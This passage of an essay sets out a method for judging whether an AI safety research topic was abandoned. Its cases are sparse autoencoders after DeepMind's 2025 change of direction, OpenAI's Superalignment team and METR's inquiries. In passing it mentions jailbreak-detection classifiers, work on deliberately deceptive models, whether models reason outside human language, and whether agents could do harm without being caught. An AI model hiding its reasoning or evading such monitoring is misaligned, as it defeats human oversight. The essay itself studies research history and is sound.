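Evidence about people, funding and the use of results can rule out explanations for a fall in publications that the count alone leaves open. For example, comparing the names on the fourteen agent foundations papers would show whether new people had started working on the topic.

### What a group says about its own work

The most direct evidence is a group's own statement that it has stopped working on the topic. If the statement is honest, it rules out secrecy and papers awaiting review as explanations for the lack of publications. It is also more credible than a claim that work continues, because a group can lose funding by saying it has stopped.

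A group's statement that it has stopped working on a topic covers only that group, and it may exaggerate how completely the work has stopped. When MIRI's leaders wrote in 2020 that their main project had largely failed, some of their staff were still trying to rescue it. Words such as "deprioritise" and "pivot" are even harder to interpret because they leave unclear how much effort remains. The group's activity in the following year helps clarify this.

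If a group has made no statement, a historian can ask whether it stopped the work. The 2025 Shallow review did this for most of the agendas that seemed to have no outputs, and according to *Methodology* it also asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts closest to their expertise. An informed answer that the work has stopped rules out secrecy, publication delays and gaps in the database as explanations for the fall in publications.

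Asking people about their work can also give misleading results. Some don't reply, some have signed confidentiality agreements, and some call a topic active because they hope to return to it. People may also say yes to "Are you still working on this?" out of politeness, so it is better to ask who last ran an experiment or worked on a proof, and when.

### Sparse autoencoders after March 2025

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving lower priority to research on sparse autoencoders. These are tools for splitting a neural network's internal activity into features that people can understand. The activity at one point in the network is a list of numbers, h. An autoencoder approximates it as

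h ≈ b + Dz

where b is a fixed offset, D is a dictionary of feature directions that the autoencoder has learned, and z gives the strength of each feature. Training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty for using many features at once, so most entries of z are zero. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept.

Before their announcement, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether these features helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They compared the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all of the network's activity at one point. They expected a classifier limited to a few features to do better on unfamiliar prompts because it would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

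The team trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts, some harmful requests and the rest harmless, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's safeguards, and the test used jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

The linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUC of about 0.999. A classifier using a single feature could not fit the training data. One using about 20 features did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

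The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's approximation, b + Dz, instead of on h. On unfamiliar prompts, these probes scored 0.048 lower with the original autoencoders and 0.039 lower after the extra training. The autoencoders were apparently discarding some information the task required.

They did help the team find a fault in its data. One of the features that best separated the two kinds of prompt responded to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless prompts included questions. The team corrected this before the comparison, and the correction probably helped the linear probes too.

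Smith and colleagues would not have changed direction because of this experiment alone, but other groups had reported similarly disappointing results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could match autoencoders even at spotting poor-quality data.

#### What the team stopped doing

The team announced a narrower change than a historian's summary might suggest. It was cutting back "fundamental" research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) "for the moment", but wrote that it was "not committing to giving up on SAEs". It would keep them as a tool and might return to the research if somebody made progress on their main faults. Meanwhile, it planned to study how training changes a model, how deliberately deceptive models work, and how models reason.

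Nine months later the same team released a large new collection of autoencoders, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). It covers every layer of the company's Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that the team had given fundamental research on such tools lower priority. But even this team had not abandoned sparse autoencoders. It had largely stopped trying to improve the method, but it still trained autoencoders and gave them to other researchers.

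#### What everyone else did

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 44 outputs under sparse coding, the heading that covers autoencoders. The 2024 edition listed 17, but the whole survey grew from about 300 links to about 800, so the topic's share stayed between 5% and 6%. The 2025 edition covers work from 30 November 2024 onwards. Some of the 44 outputs came out before the announcement, and researchers had probably begun many of the others by then.

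More recent evidence is more convincing. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of autoencoders in language processing and related areas, and sorts each by its main subject. Two of these subjects appear separately below.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All studies in the survey | 1 | 18 | 53 | 66 |
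| Design of the autoencoder | 1 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Speech and multimodal systems | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that these totals are not a growth curve. They concentrated on work from 2024 to 2026 and dated each study by the version they cited, so a 2024 preprint that a conference published in 2025 counts towards 2025. But their references include at least five preprints from August and September 2026, about a year and a half after DeepMind's announcement, which is too recent to be explained by publication delays. Work on autoencoder design, the area closest to what DeepMind had cut back, had almost reached its 2025 total by mid-October.

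More papers appeared in October 2026, including *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026).

Some of the recent work is critical of autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at ICML 2026, describes a test on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Testing a method is still research on it, but if every new paper on a topic were a refutation, the topic might be close to abandonment.

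That is not the situation here. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that autoencoders are less effective for acting on concepts people already know about but especially good for discovering ones they don't. Lamsiyah and colleagues give similar advice. For example, they cite a benchmark for controlling which language a model answers in, where a simpler method scored 84.5 and an autoencoder 42.3. They think autoencoders are more worthwhile when researchers want a set of features they can reuse for many questions.

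#### Use and successors

People who still use a topic's results have evidently not forgotten them or found them worthless. But use is weak evidence that research continues, because engineers can rely on a method for decades after people stop trying to improve it, and the results of a completed topic may be used more than those of a topic still being researched.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) contains evidence that sparse autoencoders were being both used and researched. Its June edition calls them "a valuable tool" for studying safety-related behaviour in the company's models and describes a new design from Anthropic's fellowship programme. An ordinary sparse autoencoder produces features for each token, a word or part of a word, so a long conversation yields too many to read. The fellows averaged the model's activity over a whole turn in the conversation and trained an autoencoder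 on the average.

A language model judge chose the new features as the better description of the turn 77% of the time. The right turn was picked out of ten 74% of the time using the new features, compared with 95% using ordinary features.

If research on autoencoders did stop, a historian would need to look for a successor method before calling the topic abandoned. One candidate is the study of individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in one common type of layer describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Researchers who switched to neurons for the same purpose would still be working on the same question with a different method.

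If a historian finds a successor to the topic, the question was not abandoned. If the historian searches and finds none, replacement and absorption are less likely, but only if the historian knew where to look and what the new work might be called.

### People, posts and money

The later careers of researchers who published on a topic can show whether they continued the work under another name. If they now publish on unrelated questions, a new name probably doesn't explain the lack of papers. If they joined a secretive company, their lack of papers reveals little about whether they stopped the work. Their students may also have continued it without them.

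Whether a whole field has abandoned a topic can depend on the people who cannot be traced. Suppose a topic had 12 authors, nine of whom now work on something else, and the other three have left no public record. If each of the three has a 20% chance of still working on the topic, the chance that at least one of them does is about 49%.

Newcomers are strong evidence that a topic is still active, provided they chose it recently. A doctoral student who started just before everyone else left may still be publishing four years later and be mistaken for a newcomer. A long absence of newcomers makes it less likely that a fall in papers is due to chance, since a topic that nobody joins must eventually shrink. But the last researchers can take decades to retire, as they did in invariant theory.

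The end of a research post or grant is evidence that work has not merely paused, because it makes the work harder to resume. But the researcher may continue on a general salary or in the evenings. Funding can also continue after the work has changed, since a grant's title is often broad enough to cover the holder's next project.

Public funding figures are most useful for small organisations. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* reported $74,000 for Simplex, a group that applies ideas from physics to interpretability. For sparse autoencoders, it listed the funders as "everyone, roughly" and guessed that funding was in the millions of dollars. It estimated that 10 to 50 full-time researchers worked on the topic, so the number could fall from 50 to 10 without leaving that range. The 2025 edition stopped collecting funding figures.

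Staff counts show the same false fall at the end of a series as publication counts. A reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) thought the growth in research organisations and their staff was levelling off. The author replied that it was only September, so the data did not yet include organisations that would be founded later in the year.

### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

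OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. One of its topics was weak-to-strong generalisation. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, but nobody can yet test such supervision directly. As a substitute, researchers train a stronger model on a weak model's labels and see whether the stronger model does better than the weak one.

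They measure success by the fraction of the performance gap that the student recovers:

fraction recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 81% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 70% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. In the team's December 2023 paper, GPT-4 learned from a model about as capable as GPT-2 and performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

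In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company dissolved its Superalignment team. This establishes that the team stopped work, but it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI or the field abandoned the research.

Leike went to Anthropic, where his later work on supervising AI systems was partly visible. Sutskever co-founded the secretive Safe Superintelligence Inc., so someone who followed only the team's leaders would have lost sight of him within weeks.

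Evidence about resources suggests that effort may have been lower than it seemed even before the team closed. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured up to that point. A reader of the 2024 Shallow review recalled press reports that Leike said the company was not meeting its commitments. If so, May 2024 is too late a date for the decline in effort.

It is harder to tell what OpenAI did next. The 2024 survey's entry for the company's Safety Systems team still refers to weak-to-strong generalisation and the goal of an automated alignment researcher, but the only output it lists is MLE-Bench, a test of how well AI agents do machine-learning engineering. The entry gives the staff as "80" and adds that many of them worked on preventing offensive language and copyright violations, so the figure is almost no help in estimating how many people, if any, were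 pursuing Superalignment's original goal.

Outside OpenAI, the topic survived. The 2025 Shallow review lists four outputs under weak-to-strong generalisation. Publication delays might account for one or two of these, but the survey covered the period from six to eighteen months after the team closed. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a researcher at a university centre for AI safety, places the topic under "scalable oversight" with debate and recursive reward modelling. A historian should also search for "scalable oversight", since a paper on the topic may use the broader name.

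### What access to companies could reveal

Outsiders cannot settle what happened to Superalignment's goal inside OpenAI from public sources. Somebody with access to the company might be able to.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, obtained limited access to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The report assessed the risk that AI companies could lose control of their own systems. The four companies answered a questionnaire from METR, had their lawyers and communications staff review the answers, and could redact whatever they chose. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the full material, as Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice*.

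According to Ajeya Cotra, who ran the project, METR could only ask questions that had an obvious connection to the risk of misaligned AI. It could ask whether the companies' models had designs that let them think in something other than human language, and all four companies said no. It could not ask the companies to describe their training process in detail, although an open question like that might have revealed something nobody had thought to look for.

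A historian could learn a lot by asking a company a specific question, such as whether anyone there had spent a month or more on weak-to-strong generalisation in the past year. A "no" from someone who knew enough to answer would rule out secret work, unless the company had renamed it. But the company might refuse to answer unless the question bore on a current risk. A redacted answer would be useless, since the company could be hiding either valuable research or an embarrassing failure.

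METR's later *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes to study incidents inside companies, whether their AI agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much automation is speeding up AI research. It does not propose listing research topics and the people assigned to them, so it would not supply the missing evidence.

If AI agents do more of the research, a company could move all its staff off a topic and leave agents running experiments on it. Investigators would then need to check whether the topic still has computing power assigned to it, as well as staff.

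Cotra's essay discusses a much more radical proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Roughly, outsiders could see whatever a company's own researchers can see, including training code and experimental results. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and customers' data would stay protected. With that access, a historian could look up the date of the last experiment on a topic instead of inferring it from papers. Even then, the records might not show whether the researchers meant to return to the topic.

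In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can reach their own conclusions. Such openness would expose extremely valuable company secrets, and Cotra expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors. An investigator who reports that a company has dropped a topic should still say which teams answered, what they were asked, and how much the company redacted.

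Researchers at rival companies may not know whether a topic was abandoned. Cotra says they too learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, which often lack the detail they need.

### A standard for claims of abandonment

A historian who wants to write without qualification that a topic was abandoned should do five things:

1. Name the person, group or field that supposedly abandoned it, and check that the question is still open.
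2. Show that the silence has lasted longer than the topic's normal gaps and publication delays.
3. Check the coverage and recall of the search against a list of known works.
4. Look for successors that share the topic's question or method, whatever their name.
5. Find at least one direct sign from people or resources, such as a statement by the group, former authors who confirm that they stopped, or the end of the relevant posts.

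The direct sign is necessary because the other checks depend mostly on public documents. Secret research could pass unnoticed through all of them.

The claim that a topic was abandoned is established if it meets all five conditions. It is likely if there is a direct sign of abandonment and no known successor, but one of the other checks is incomplete. It is undetermined if the evidence fits continued work about as well as it fits abandonment. It is false if someone can point to deliberate work on the topic that continued.

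| Claim | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Superalignment team stopped working on weak-to-strong generalisation as a team | OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 and its leaders left, so any later work at the company was another team's | Established |
| MIRI abandoned the research directions it began in 2017 | Its leaders gave up on them as their main work in 2020 and later turned to policy, but the results were secret and some staff had continued | Likely |
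| OpenAI abandoned the goal of an automated alignment researcher | The team is gone, but public sources do not show what other teams did | Undetermined |
| The field abandoned sparse autoencoders after March 2025 | New research was still appearing in October 2026 | False |
| The field abandoned agent foundations between 2020 and 2025 | Eight conference papers in 2025, and ten outputs in that year's Shallow review | False |

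The verdict on MIRI could change to "established" if the people who tried to rescue the 2017 directions said when they stopped. A record of who worked on the automated researcher after May 2024 would probably settle the OpenAI case. The two false claims needed much less investigation, because one group's continued work is enough to refute a claim that the whole field abandoned a topic.

Before concluding that a topic was abandoned, a historian has to check whether later work continued it, perhaps under another name. A historian who skipped this check in 2024 could have called externalised reasoning oversight abandoned shortly before it reappeared as chain-of-thought monitoring.

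### Whether the standard is too strict

Historians could object that hardly any claim about the past would meet all five conditions. They often work with incomplete records, and nobody expects them to interview every scientist before writing that interest in a theory faded. If they had to prove that no researcher was still working on a topic, they could almost never write that a field had abandoned it.

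The objection is right about unqualified claims, but historians can report degrees of confidence. In the earlier example with 1,000 topics, a fall in the count raised the probability of abandonment from 30% to about 46%. Suppose the main former authors then all tell the historian they have stopped. If that would happen for 80% of abandoned topics and 10% of live ones, the probability rises to about 87%. If a search for successors also finds nothing, as it would for 90% of abandoned topics and 30% of live ones, the probability rises to about 95%.

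This calculation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the topic is live, but often they aren't. A change of name can both lower the publication count and hide the successor, so 95% could be too high. Former authors would probably know the new name, so their answers are especially valuable here. A historian with this evidence could reasonably write that researchers had "probably abandoned" the topic, and explain what that judgement is based on.

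A weaker claim is often more informative. For example, the claim that Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its research on improving sparse autoencoders in March 2025 needs only the team's own announcement as evidence. The claim also specifies who changed course, when, and which part of the work was affected.

Some of the conditions are easier to meet for older topics, and others are harder. After fifty years, publication delays no longer matter, but the people who could have answered questions may be dead and their employers' records lost. Obituaries, letters and lists of former students can then replace interviews, much as biographies did in Fisher's study of the last invariant theorists.
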